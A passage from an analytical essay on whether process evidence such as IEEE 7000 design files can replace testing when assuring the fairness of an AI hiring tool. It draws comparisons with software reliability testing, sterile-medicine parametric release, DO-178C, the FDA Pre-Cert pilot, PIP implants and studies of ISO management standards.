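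Butler and Finelli reached similar figures at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that testing for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight would be expected to take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also asked whether engineers could shorten the test by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last necessary fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

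Process evidence is weakest when engineers cannot run such tests and are tempted to rely on it instead. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who can test for only a thousand hours and wants to trust a system whose typical time to failure is a million hours. This assessor must be almost certain that the system is that reliable before the test starts. A record of earlier products could justify that belief only if those products had run long enough to reveal such rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini later rejected the idea of one fixed limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

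The reliability required of hiring tools is well within what testing can demonstrate. Being 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes 46,000 representative trials without a failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini's 2000 paper. A tool that drafts letters automatically can easily produce that many, but a person or another program has to check them. If a program does, the test result is only as reliable as that program's judgments. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging answers had become more important.

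In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that where people can measure reliability, following a standard alone may make them miss opportunities to reduce risk. A vendor of hiring software therefore can't excuse missing tests by citing the example of aircraft.

### Evidence that shares a mistake

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two checks is valid only if their errors are independent. If a first test passes 95 of 100 compliant tools and 10 of 100 non-compliant ones, an independent second test of the same quality would pass about 90 of those 95 and one of those 10. A tool that passed both tests would then have a 99% probability of being compliant.

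Suppose the second laboratory uses the first one's data on which applicants were suitable, and these data come from supervisors who underrated women. It will probably approve most of the bad tools that the first laboratory approved. If it passes 8 of those 10 bad tools and 94 of the 95 good ones, a tool that passes both tests has a 92% probability of complying. The probability was 90% after one test, so the second test adds about as much as the weak audit did.

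Software engineers encountered this problem when they tried to make systems safer by having separate teams write the same program. If the versions failed independently, the system could outvote a faulty one and be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers can't assume independence and would need an impossible amount of testing to demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that different teams make similar errors and that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

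Design files and tests can also share mistakes. A laboratory that builds its tests from the Value Register will overlook the same applicants that the vendor's team missed, so a system can pass both the audit and the test because of one oversight. To avoid this, the buyer could have the laboratory list the affected groups itself before it sees the register.

The best second check is often one that finds different faults from the first, even if it is weaker on its own. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about methods of finding software errors. By the same reasoning, a buyer who already has a good fairness test may gain more from an audit that can discover a forgotten group of applicants than from another fairness test.

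### An assurance case for the ranking tool

Multiplying probabilities works for a single, well-defined requirement. A buyer usually has to judge something broader from several kinds of evidence, and an assurance case lays out how that evidence fits together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that demonstrates a claim about a system. A good case also lists findings that would weaken or refute a step in the argument. Some engineers call this counter-evidence "defeaters".

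The table gives a short case that an employer's use of the ranking tool for warehouse jobs in one country will be fair to women and men over the next year. Its entries are illustrative.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Kind | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ratio of at least 0.8 among the top twenty is a suitable standard of fairness here | Interview notes, and register entries on who agreed and who objected | Process | Nobody asked applicants who write in a second language |
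| 2. The tool reaches that ratio | Laboratory test of version 3 | Test | The interval runs from 0.69 to 1.08 |
| 3. The applicants in the test resemble next year's | Record of how the laboratory drew the sample, and a comparison with recent applications | Both | The employer starts recruiting in another region |
| 4. The employer uses the version that the laboratory tested | Release and installation records | Process | The supplier has updated the language model |
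| 5. Recruiters follow the ranking as the test assumed | Interview rates for men and women, measured in use | Test | Recruiters double-check only the women |
| 6. Someone will notice and act if the ratio falls | Monitoring plan, named person in charge, and quarterly figures | Both | Nobody has the authority to switch the tool off |

The claim follows if all six steps hold, but step 2 does not yet hold because its test was too small. To support the claim, the buyer would need to pay for a larger test, since a more detailed design file would not fix this problem.

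A larger test would not help with step 1 either, because testing more applicants cannot show that 0.8 is strict enough. Step 4 needs process evidence too. The National Research Council says that cases like this will inevitably rely on evidence about the development process, for instance to show that the software in use is the software that was tested.

Small doubts add up in a long argument. If the buyer is 95% sure of each of the six steps, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all six hold is only 74%. Without assuming independence, it could be as low as 70%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the buyer would need to be about 99% sure of each step.

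The National Research Council also advises developers to build the case along with the system, because writing one afterwards is usually not feasible. As a rule of thumb, reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as building it. A buyer who has to spend weeks working out the vendor's argument has some reason to think the argument isn't clear enough.

### Arguing that a system is ethical

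IEEE 7000 has an annex called "Case for Ethics", a name that suggests an ethical counterpart to the safety cases some industries require. The annex is at most two pages long, according to the contents list of the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition. Like the other annexes, it is only informative, so a buyer who wants such a case should require it in the contract.

The Value Register supplies much of the material for an assurance case, such as each threat and its control, but the case would also need reasons to think the controls are enough.

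Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023) offer a fuller template in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Its main claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. The argument rests on the principles of justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for human autonomy, with transparency in a supporting role. It covers how the system's benefits, remaining risks and effects on people's autonomy are distributed across the affected groups, and whether that distribution is fair. The paper's worked example is a hypothetical robotaxi service.

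The ranking tool would save recruiters time, while rejected applicants would bear most of the risk and have no say in whether the employer uses it. The template makes this imbalance hard to omit. The vendor would need process evidence to show that it had identified the groups and heard their views, and test results to show how large the risks are.

A known weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them want them to succeed. An official review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway". An ethics case invites the same error, and accidents are less likely to expose it because harm such as bias in a hiring tool is harder to see than a crash.

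Another objection is that a neat diagram can make a contested judgement look like a deduction. Two careful teams could accept the same four principles and still disagree about whether time saved for recruiters justifies a small risk to applicants. They can't settle this with numbers, because calculating a likelihood ratio for "ethically acceptable" would require a set of systems that everyone already agreed were acceptable or unacceptable. The template's defenders can fairly reply that the teams would disagree even without the diagram, and that critics can at least see from a written case which step to attack.

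Assurance also depends on who has to accept the case. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have accepted the case for it and have sufficient confidence in the case's main claim. If those stakeholders are only the vendor and the employer, they could accept a weak case that suits them both. The employer could guard against this by paying an independent critic to fill in the counter-evidence column and by letting applicants' representatives reject the first step.

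## Where other industries let process evidence replace testing

A vendor that wants buyers to accept the ranking tool based on its design file can point to other industries. Manufacturers sell injections from batches that nobody has tested for microbes, and airliners fly on software whose failure rate nobody measured beforehand. These precedents help the vendor only if its situation is similar, so a buyer needs to know what the process evidence replaced, why testing was inadequate or too expensive, what linked the process to the result, and what happened afterwards.

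### Sterile medicines

Manufacturers sterilise many injections after sealing them in their final containers, often with steam. Traditionally, a laboratory then takes some containers from each batch, puts their contents into nutrient media and waits at least 14 days to see whether anything grows. Under parametric release, the manufacturer skips this sterility test and releases the batch if records of the sterilisation cycle show that temperature, time and other critical parameters stayed within set limits.

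The sterility test is weak because the sample is small. The *TGA guidelines for sterility testing of therapeutic goods* (2006), from Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, set a minimum of 20 containers for a large batch of injections. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, the chance that all 20 containers are clean is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the test finds the contamination only about 18% of the time. Testing 100 containers would find it 63% of the time. If one container in a thousand is contaminated, a sample of 20 has a 2% chance of including a contaminated one.

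*Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia, requires manufacturers to keep the chance of a microbe surviving in any one container to no more than one in a million. By the rule of three, a laboratory would have to test about three million containers and find no microbes in any of them to show this with 95% confidence. The test involves opening each container, so none of them could be sold afterward.

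Sterility tests also give false alarms. The Therapeutic Goods Administration reports that even skilled operators accidentally contaminate about one control sample in 5,000. If the medicine meets its target of one contaminated unit in a million, a positive result is roughly 200 times more likely to come from the laboratory than from the product. The nutrient media also support only some kinds of microbe, so the test can miss others.

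*Parametric Release of Moist Heat Sterilized Products* (Sadowski and Langille, 2022) calls the sterility test "wholly incapable" of supporting a claim that finished products are sterile. Sadowski works for the manufacturer Baxter, and manufacturers save time and money by dropping the test. But regulators have reached a similar view. According to the European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), part of the EU's rules on making medicines, the test can reveal only major failures, such as contamination of a large number of containers.

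### How heat became a substitute for the test

Manufacturers can calculate a risk of one in a million because heat kills microbes at a predictable rate. Let *D* be the number of minutes at 121 °C that kills 90% of a particular organism, and let *N* be the number of organisms in a container at the start. After *t* minutes, the expected number of survivors is

*N* × 10^(−*t*/*D*).

The USP's *Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products* explains that a container starting with ten organisms needs seven tenfold reductions to reach a one-in-a-million chance of a survivor. If each tenfold reduction takes one minute (a *D* of one minute), that takes seven minutes. Some manufacturers use an "overkill" cycle, equivalent to at least 12 minutes at this temperature. With the same *D*, 12 minutes would reduce even a million spores to an expected one-millionth of a survivor.

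The manufacturer checks the formula during validation by placing biological indicators, which typically carry about a million heat-resistant spores, in the steriliser and confirming that the spores die off as the temperature readings predict. This tests the process under much harsher conditions than the product should ever present. The final step to one in a million is still an extrapolation, but from quantities that the manufacturer has measured.

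A regulator has to approve parametric release in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted it for steam-sterilised medicines since 1985, according to the FDA's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010). The manufacturer must explain which parameters it treats as critical and what could go wrong, and must put a monitor in every load to show that the load went through the steriliser. If any critical parameter is outside its limits, the manufacturer cannot use a passing sterility test to justify releasing the batch.

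The European Commission also expects manufacturers to have a good record of complying with manufacturing rules, and expects at least two independent checks of each sterilisation record, for instance by two people. Manufacturers have to assess any change that might affect sterility before they make it. If a change to the equipment would significantly affect a critical parameter, the USP requires them to validate the process again.

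These conditions exclude many products. Some medicines cannot withstand sterilisation in the final container, so manufacturers fill the containers in a clean environment and try to keep microbes out. Because this process has no step that kills microbes, manufacturers cannot calculate how many survive, and the sterility test remains compulsory.

Firms have been slow to use parametric release. In American Pharmaceutical Review's *Parametric Release*, the FDA microbiologist Stevens-Riley reports that a second American firm won approval only in 1996 and that 12 firms have been approved in all. After the FDA published its guidance in 2010, two more firms applied and one won approval. One obstacle is that the FDA normally wants a production history that includes sterility test results, so a manufacturer usually has to run the test for some time, on the same product or a very similar one, before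 it can stop.

An older accident shows why regulators want more than one person to read the records. A British inquiry in 1972 investigated contaminated infusion fluid at Devonport Hospital, where five patients had died. Hansard (1972), the record of Parliament, quotes its conclusion that the fundamental cause was "human failings" at the manufacturer, from carelessness to poor management. *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, by Meers, Calder and colleagues, reports that only part of the batch had gone through faulty sterilisation. A small sample can easily miss such a fault if the sample comes from the properly heated part. Temperature readings from the whole load are more likely to reveal it, but somebody has to read them and stop the batch.

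Another difference is that the steriliser's record contains measurements of what happened to this particular batch, whereas a Value Register mostly records what people discussed, decided and planned. The register's few measurements, such as the ratio of 0.84 in the vendor's trial, come from tests.

### Aviation software

In aviation, process evidence replaced one kind of test, the statistical demonstration that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that this would take far too long. Regulators instead assess airborne software against DO-178C, which sets objectives for planning, developing and verifying software.

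The effort DO-178C requires depends on how much harm a failure could do. Before applying the standard, engineers assess the safety of the whole aircraft system and assign the software one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The figures below for the top three levels come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software. "With independence" means that someone other than the developer must do the checking.

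| Level | Possible effect of a failure | Associated failure rate per hour | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | At most 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | At most 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | At most 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |

Developers following DO-178C still test extensively. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, they verify software by reviewing it and testing it against its requirements, and use analysis where testing would be inconclusive or too expensive. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If software deploys a brake only when the wheels are turning and the pilot has armed the system, the tests must show that failing either condition alone prevents deployment. A hiring vendor could not reasonably cite DO-178C as a reason to skip testing,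 because the process would have required hundreds of tests.

Engineers disagree about what the failure rates in the table mean. It is hard to believe that meeting the Level A objectives guarantees less than one failure in a billion hours, though someone could easily read the table that way. Level A has two more objectives than Level B, and 12 more that require independence, yet the associated failure rate is a hundred times lower. Nobody has shown that these additions make software a hundred times more reliable. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* accepts that there is no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors, and gives this as the reason for relying on design processes.

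Defenders of the levels can reply that the failure rate is a target for the whole aircraft system, while the level determines how much care its software needs and was never meant as a prediction. This seems right to me as engineering practice, but it means a buyer can learn little from a Level A approval about how often the software will fail, which is the information they would find most useful.

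When DO-178C appeared in late 2011, nobody had attributed a fatal airliner accident to a software error. That record covers far more hours than any laboratory could run. It does not show how much the process contributed, because airliners also have duplicate systems and trained crews, and investigators study every crash so that engineers can correct its cause.

The record also depends on what counts as a software error. Winkler traced the two Boeing 737 Max crashes to the goals behind the design, and a process that only checks software against its requirements would not catch such a mistake. IEEE 7000 tries to address problems with those goals, so the two standards could complement each other.

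### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA tried something closer to what the hiring vendor wants. Developers update medical software often, and the FDA thought its device rules, which date from 1976, were too slow to keep up. In 2017 it launched a "precertification" (Pre-Cert) pilot, in which it would assess the developer once and then review each product less closely, or perhaps not at all.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the plan's four parts. The FDA would appraise the developer's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", decide whether a given product needed review before sale, conduct a shorter review if it did, and monitor how the product performed in use.

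The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) lists three assumptions behind the appraisals, the first being that consistent and rigorous use of appropriate processes results in safe and effective software. The buyer of the ranking tool must assume almost the same thing to infer a fair shortlist from a good design file.

The FDA planned two checks of its approach. Staff went back to products they had already reviewed and considered whether a summary of the developer's appraisal could have replaced some of the documents. For new products, they would prepare a mock application based on the appraisal and a shorter review, and compare it with the product's ordinary review, which still determined whether it could go on sale.

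In the first exercise, reviewers could work with a bare statement that the developer was precertified, if they did not have to look further, or with a detailed report that they could examine in relation to the device. Mid-length summaries raised more questions than they answered. A buyer who receives a four-page summary of the ranking tool's Value Register may have the same problem.

The second exercise never had enough products. The pilot had only nine participants, because a law on government paperwork requires special approval before an agency asks the same questions of ten or more respondents. The FDA also limited the pilot to one legal route, for new kinds of device, and could not require participants to supply more information than existing law did.

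In its appraisals, the FDA found that measurements of how a developer's processes performed, such as data on complaints, defects and withdrawn releases, were more informative than the written procedures alone. It collected 250 such indicators and metrics. It also found that developers differed in maturity. Some could show that they had followed a procedure, while others could point to a case where they had used the data to improve a device. But the FDA had not fixed its criteria in advance, and the results of the early appraisals were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions.

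The FDA concluded that appraising an organisation could not replace specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such reviews were especially valuable for new or higher-risk ones. Even for low-risk devices, it wanted further work to identify those for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It still thought that a thorough appraisal could shorten the remaining reviews, because some information about a developer applies to all its products.

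The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and said that the approach was not practical under existing law. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, mentions an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority and now felt vindicated. Jones (2022), in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, complained that the report contained no key findings. That is too harsh, given what the FDA said about clinical and cybersecurity reviews. But Jones has a point, because the legal obstacles take up much of the report and can distract from a simpler problem, which is that the pilot had too few products to show whether well-appraised developers make safer software.

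In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. The FDA still reviews a device first, but it can now also approve the manufacturer's plan for future changes, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe. EU law required a notified body to assess its conformity, and PIP used a route that centred on the manufacturer's quality system. It appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to the National Law Review, TÜV Rheinland's task included auditing the quality system, examining the design of the implants and carrying out surveillance after they went on sale. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the factory. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants themselves examined.

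PIP was meanwhile filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). PIP had become insolvent, so Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checks of the business records, unannounced visits and product tests would have exposed the fraud.

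Testing was adequate here and not especially expensive. Suppose that three-quarters of PIP's implants contained the wrong silicone (an illustrative figure), and that an inspector bought five at random from hospitals for chemical analysis. The chance that all five contained the approved gel would be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Testing five implants would therefore almost certainly have caught PIP, whereas a sample of 20 injections usually misses contamination that affects 1% of them. The case for replacing a sterility test does not apply to faults that affect most units of a product.

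National courts disagreed about who should bear the loss. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts had so far rejected such claims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's court what the law required of a notified body.

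The EU court ruled on 16 February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). However, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take steps to make sure the manufacturer met the law. The court also found that notified bodies act to protect the people who receive the devices, but it left the bodies' liability to national law (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

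Under the rule, auditors are unlikely to find evidence of fraud if they examine only what the manufacturer shows them. The EU changed the rule for medical devices within months. Its Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in April 2017 and applied from May 2021, required notified bodies to audit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and to test samples during those audits. Lawmakers thus put product tests back into a procedure that had relied mainly on the quality system.

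### The conditions for substitution

Among the four cases, only parametric release let process evidence fully replace a test of the finished product and kept regulators' confidence. The other three show what can be missing. Four cases cannot prove a general rule, but they suggest four conditions for replacing testing. The result must be measurable, because otherwise nobody can find out whether the process produces it. The link between process and result must be validated, because without that even a perfect process record is not evidence about the product. The process must stay the same, because the validation does not cover a changed process. Finally, an outsider must check the record, because it may otherwise be false.

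| Condition | Parametric release | DO-178C | Pre-Cert | PIP | Ranking tool under IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable result | Yes | Only over long use | Yes, for each device | Yes | For selection rates, but not for dignity |
| Validated link from process to result | Yes | Disputed | Assumed | Defeated by fraud | Not shown |
| Stable process | Yes, with new validation after major changes | Changes controlled | Differed between developers | No | Differs between teams and products |
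| Outside checks | Approval and inspection | Approval by regulators | Ordinary review continued | Announced visits | Voluntary |

The vendor can measure fairness, at least if both sides accept the selection ratio as the measure. But when a result is easy to measure, there is little reason to replace the test. There is more reason to replace it for dignity, but the vendor has no measurable result there. Parametric release avoids this problem because manufacturers can measure the killing of a million spores and then calculate what happens to ten.

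The laboratory could run a similar test of the rule that rejection letters must never mention an applicant's health, using a thousand applications full of medical detail in place of the spores. If the tool kept all of that detail out of the letters, the buyer would have good reason to be encouraged. But language models have no equivalent of *D*, so no formula converts success on difficult applications into a failure rate for ordinary ones. The test applications might also lack the kinds of difficulty that cause the tool to fail.

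A validated link would require the kind of measured record discussed earlier, preferably alongside results from similar systems built without IEEE 7000. The FDA did not establish such a link, even though it had more money and better access to developers than any buyer of hiring software.

Stability is also a problem. A steriliser runs the same cycle every time, while the results of IEEE 7000 depend heavily on the Value Lead. The vendor could, however, stabilise one part of its process, the way it releases and installs the software.

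The laboratory could then test version 3 thoroughly for warehouse jobs, and the vendor could show each new employer that it had installed exactly that version with the same settings. This is easier with software than with medicine, because a technician can compare the digital fingerprints of two files and detect any difference. For employers with similar applicants and similar ways of using the ranking, these records could replace a repeat test. If the vendor changed the model, the laboratory would have to test again.

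Outside checks are the easiest condition to meet, since the buyer can write them into the contract. Given the PIP case, the buyer should want more than access to the design file on an agreed date. An independent tester could send applications through the live service without telling the vendor, and compare the scores with those in the laboratory's report. This would reveal whether the vendor had documented one model and sold another.

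Supporters of value-based engineering can object that the comparison is unfair. People agreed that injections should contain no living microbes long before anyone designed a steriliser. They have not agreed on what is owed to applicants rejected by a hiring tool, and IEEE 7000 is meant to help a team work that out. Its interviews and ranking of values do not replace a test, because no test could answer that question. Supporters can also cite aviation when a value has no accepted measure, since aviation regulators rely on a disciplined process for the claims that testing cannot verify.

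Most of this argument is convincing. It defends the process as a way of finding requirements, which a vendor needs whatever the tests show, but it does not help a vendor that offers the file as proof of fair shortlists. The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it looks. Aviation engineers test whatever they can and learn from accidents, but nobody investigates when a suitable applicant fails to get an interview.

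Supporters could start gathering the missing evidence with the stricter test of rejection letters suggested earlier, in which applicants explain in their own words why they were rejected. Vendors could publish the results for tools built with and without the method. If tools built with the method did consistently better over several years, a buyer might reasonably test the next one less. Similarly, manufacturers of injections ran the sterility test for years before regulators let them stop.

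## What studies show about the effects of process standards

Researchers have compared results with and without older process standards, mostly in factories. These comparisons are hard to interpret, mainly because organisations choose whether to certify, and careful ones may do so more often. Suppose, for illustration, that careful vendors build hiring tools with a selection ratio of 0.9 and careless ones build tools with a ratio of 0.7, whatever standard they follow. If 80% of certified vendors are careful and only 40% of the others are, certified tools average 0.86 and the rest average 0.78. A buyer could easily attribute that gap to the standard, even though the standard had no effect in this example.

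The error can also make a standard look less effective than it is, because companies with bad records may certify to repair their reputations. Researchers try to deal with both problems by pairing certified firms with similar uncertified ones, or by comparing how much each group changed instead of where it ended up. These methods can only allow for differences that someone recorded or that stay constant over time, so they are less reliable than the random assignment in the Gujarat trial.

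### ISO 9001 and workplace injuries

ISO 9001 covers how a company manages quality. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied what happens to employees when their employer adopts it. In a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies, they matched adopters with similar firms that had not adopted the standard. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

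The two results are compatible because a cut finger and a broken back each count as one injury. If a company prevents only minor injuries, its injury rate improves but its costs barely change. Similarly, a vendor could report progress by reducing only the minor complaints about its ranking tool.

Adopters were also far less likely to go out of business. Good management systems may explain some of this difference, but a company that expects to close next year is unlikely to pay for certification, and matching on size and industry does not account for what owners expect. Closures may distort the injury figures too. If the worst-run firms without ISO 9001 close and drop out of the data, the remaining firms without it look safer, and the standard's apparent benefit shrinks.

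ISO 9001 is a quality standard, so a small effect on injuries does not mean it failed. The small effect does suggest that a company can become more orderly without getting much better at something the standard does not cover.

### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, gives a fairer test because it was designed to address pollution. It dates from 1996 and follows the same cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. Coglianese explains in *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy* that companies analyse their own risks and write their own policies. IEEE 7000 similarly lets a project team choose its values and thresholds.

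In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for each facility's history of emissions and violations, and the possibility that performance influenced the decision to certify.

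In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a companion study of about 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash examined how long each facility was out of compliance with government rules. They concluded that ISO 14001 improved the records of certified facilities. They explain this by comparing certification to membership of a club with a good name. Setting up the system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, and the firm gets a reputation in return. One plant manager told them that the facility advertised its certification by flying an ISO 14001 flag.

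Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this explanation. Any firm could join, even one with a poor record, if it was willing to bear the cost of the system.

These plants also differ from the vendor of the ranking tool in that they had legal emission limits, and government inspectors could punish violations whether or not a plant had a certificate. The studies therefore measure what a process standard adds to performance rules, and provide little evidence about what it would achieve in place of them.

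If reputation is the motive, firms should work hardest on the harm that outsiders can see. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, compared pollution across countries and argue that firms use ISO 14001 to reduce visible air pollution more than less visible water pollution. The effect also depended on how strict a country's own regulations were. If the hiring vendor behaves the same way, it will work harder on its selection ratio, which a journalist can calculate from a spreadsheet, than on its rejection letters, which few outsiders will ever read.

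An average can also hide large differences between sites. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) examined US makers of transport equipment and suggested encouraging large firms to adopt the standard. In an earlier version of the study, Nemati and colleagues found that certification reduced on-site toxic releases among the top 10% of polluters, but not off-site releases. A regulator who counted only on-site releases would therefore have overestimated the benefit.

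Researchers still disagree about how well environmental management systems work. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) lists Potoski and Prakash among those who see promise in such systems and names others who are less optimistic. Coglianese reviewed ISO 14001 and certification schemes for forests and green buildings, and found modest participation and environmental effects that seem "rather small". These schemes may not represent voluntary standards in general, because Coglianese chose them partly for being well studied.

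The studies probably disagree partly because firms use the same standard differently. Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and described much of their activity as ceremonial, the symbolic compliance that auditors have to watch for. If some certified plants overhaul their operations and others only produce paperwork, the average effect will be small and will depend on which plants a researcher samples. That average also won't reliably predict the effect at any single vendor.

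### When the law requires planning

Governments can reduce the problem of self-selection by making the process compulsory. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies* that US environmental regulators had for decades ignored what went on inside firms, as long as the firms installed the required equipment or met their emission limits. Fourteen states, including Massachusetts under the law described earlier, then began to require factories to plan how to use or release less of certain toxic chemicals.

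Bennear (2007) compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, in a panel of about 31,000. The method subtracts the change in releases in states without a planning law from the change in states with one. If releases fell by 40% in states with a law and by 15% in the others over the same years (illustrative figures), the law's estimated effect is a 25-percentage-point reduction. Subtracting removes the effect of national trends, such as a recession or cleaner technology that every factory bought.

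Bennear estimated that the laws reduced reported releases by roughly 30%, and that plants subject to them were more likely to change production to avoid creating waste. The effect lasted about six years and then faded. One plausible reason is that plants find the cheap improvements when they write their first plan and have fewer left to find in later ones.

This is probably the best evidence in favour of process rules. Nearly all the plants in a state had to plan, including those whose managers would never have volunteered. Some selection remains, because states that pass such laws may differ from states that don't, and may have been about to clean up anyway. The factories also reported their own releases, and a plant that had just written a plan to reduce a chemical had some reason to report a reduction.

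Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry, shows how a process code can fail. The industry's trade association launched it in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster in India damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Members promised to follow codes of good management. In the programme's early years, nobody outside the industry checked that they did, and members that fell short faced no real penalty.

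King and Lenox (2000) followed about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved faster than other chemical firms, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They compared rates of improvement because companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, so comparing pollution levels would have been unfair to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants.

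The obvious difference between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 is that ISO 14001 certification requires an outside audit, and Potoski and Prakash think audits help deter deliberate violations. The comparison at most suggests that audits matter, because the two schemes also covered different industries and had different requirements. Still, a vendor that declares its own conformity with IEEE 7000 is closer to the early members of Responsible Care than to a factory with a certified system.

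### What VBE adds to a list of ideas

The best-documented experiment on value-based engineering (VBE) examines an early step, the search for values. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) tests whether VBE's three ethical questions produce more and different ideas than a product roadmap, the plan of future features that many technology companies use.

The participants were 71 master's students of information systems in Vienna. Twelve worked on an app that organises bicycle couriers who deliver restaurant food, and 24 worked on an imaginary smart teddy bear. A year later, another 35 worked in 18 teams on a telemedicine platform. The platform was a real start-up, and its chief executive presented it to the students.

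Everyone did the tasks in the same order. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, the students drew up a roadmap based on technology, competitors and what users might want. They then had six hours of teaching on the three ethical theories, analysed the same product from each perspective, and proposed product features in response. The researchers counted an idea only the first time a student mentioned it, so if a student wrote "privacy" in the roadmap, they did not count it again when that student repeated it later.

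| Average per participant or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas related to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible harmful effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Kinds of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The ethical questions produced more than three times as many value ideas as the roadmaps. The ratio was about five for the courier app and 2.4 for the telemedicine platform. Technical values, such as security or ease of use, made up 62% of the ideas in the roadmaps but only 5% in the ethical analyses, where students wrote about human contact between couriers, or whether a child who always has a digital companion will be less brave without it.

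The ethical task told students to look for harms and the roadmap task did not, a weakness in the comparison that a larger sample would not fix. The zero in the table therefore mostly shows that people don't list harms when nobody asks for them. Bednar and Spiekermann were surprised that no roadmap mentioned any harms, and they can fairly say that real companies plan with roadmaps that also leave them out. But a team might get much of the benefit without any moral philosophy by asking one plain question, such as "Who could this hurt, and how?" The study had no group that tried this.

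Students also had three rounds of the ethical task and only one of the roadmap. The utilitarian analysis alone, which came first, produced an average of 9.3 value ideas, 1.7 times the roadmap's figure. This is still a clear advantage, but much smaller than the headline result. By the time they reached the ethical questions, the students had also had twice as much teaching and already knew the product.

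Counting each idea only once favors the roadmap on quantity, because the roadmap gets credit for every shared idea, but it favors the ethical list on originality. The researchers scored an idea as more original when fewer participants had mentioned it. Common ideas such as IT security often came up in the roadmap, so they were removed from the same person's ethical list, which made that list look more original than it was.

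Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order and ask readers to interpret their statistical tests with caution. Two coders sorted the ideas into categories. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 for the toy and 0.65 for the courier app, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. That agreement is respectable for material this untidy, but low enough that another pair of coders would have arrived at somewhat different counts.

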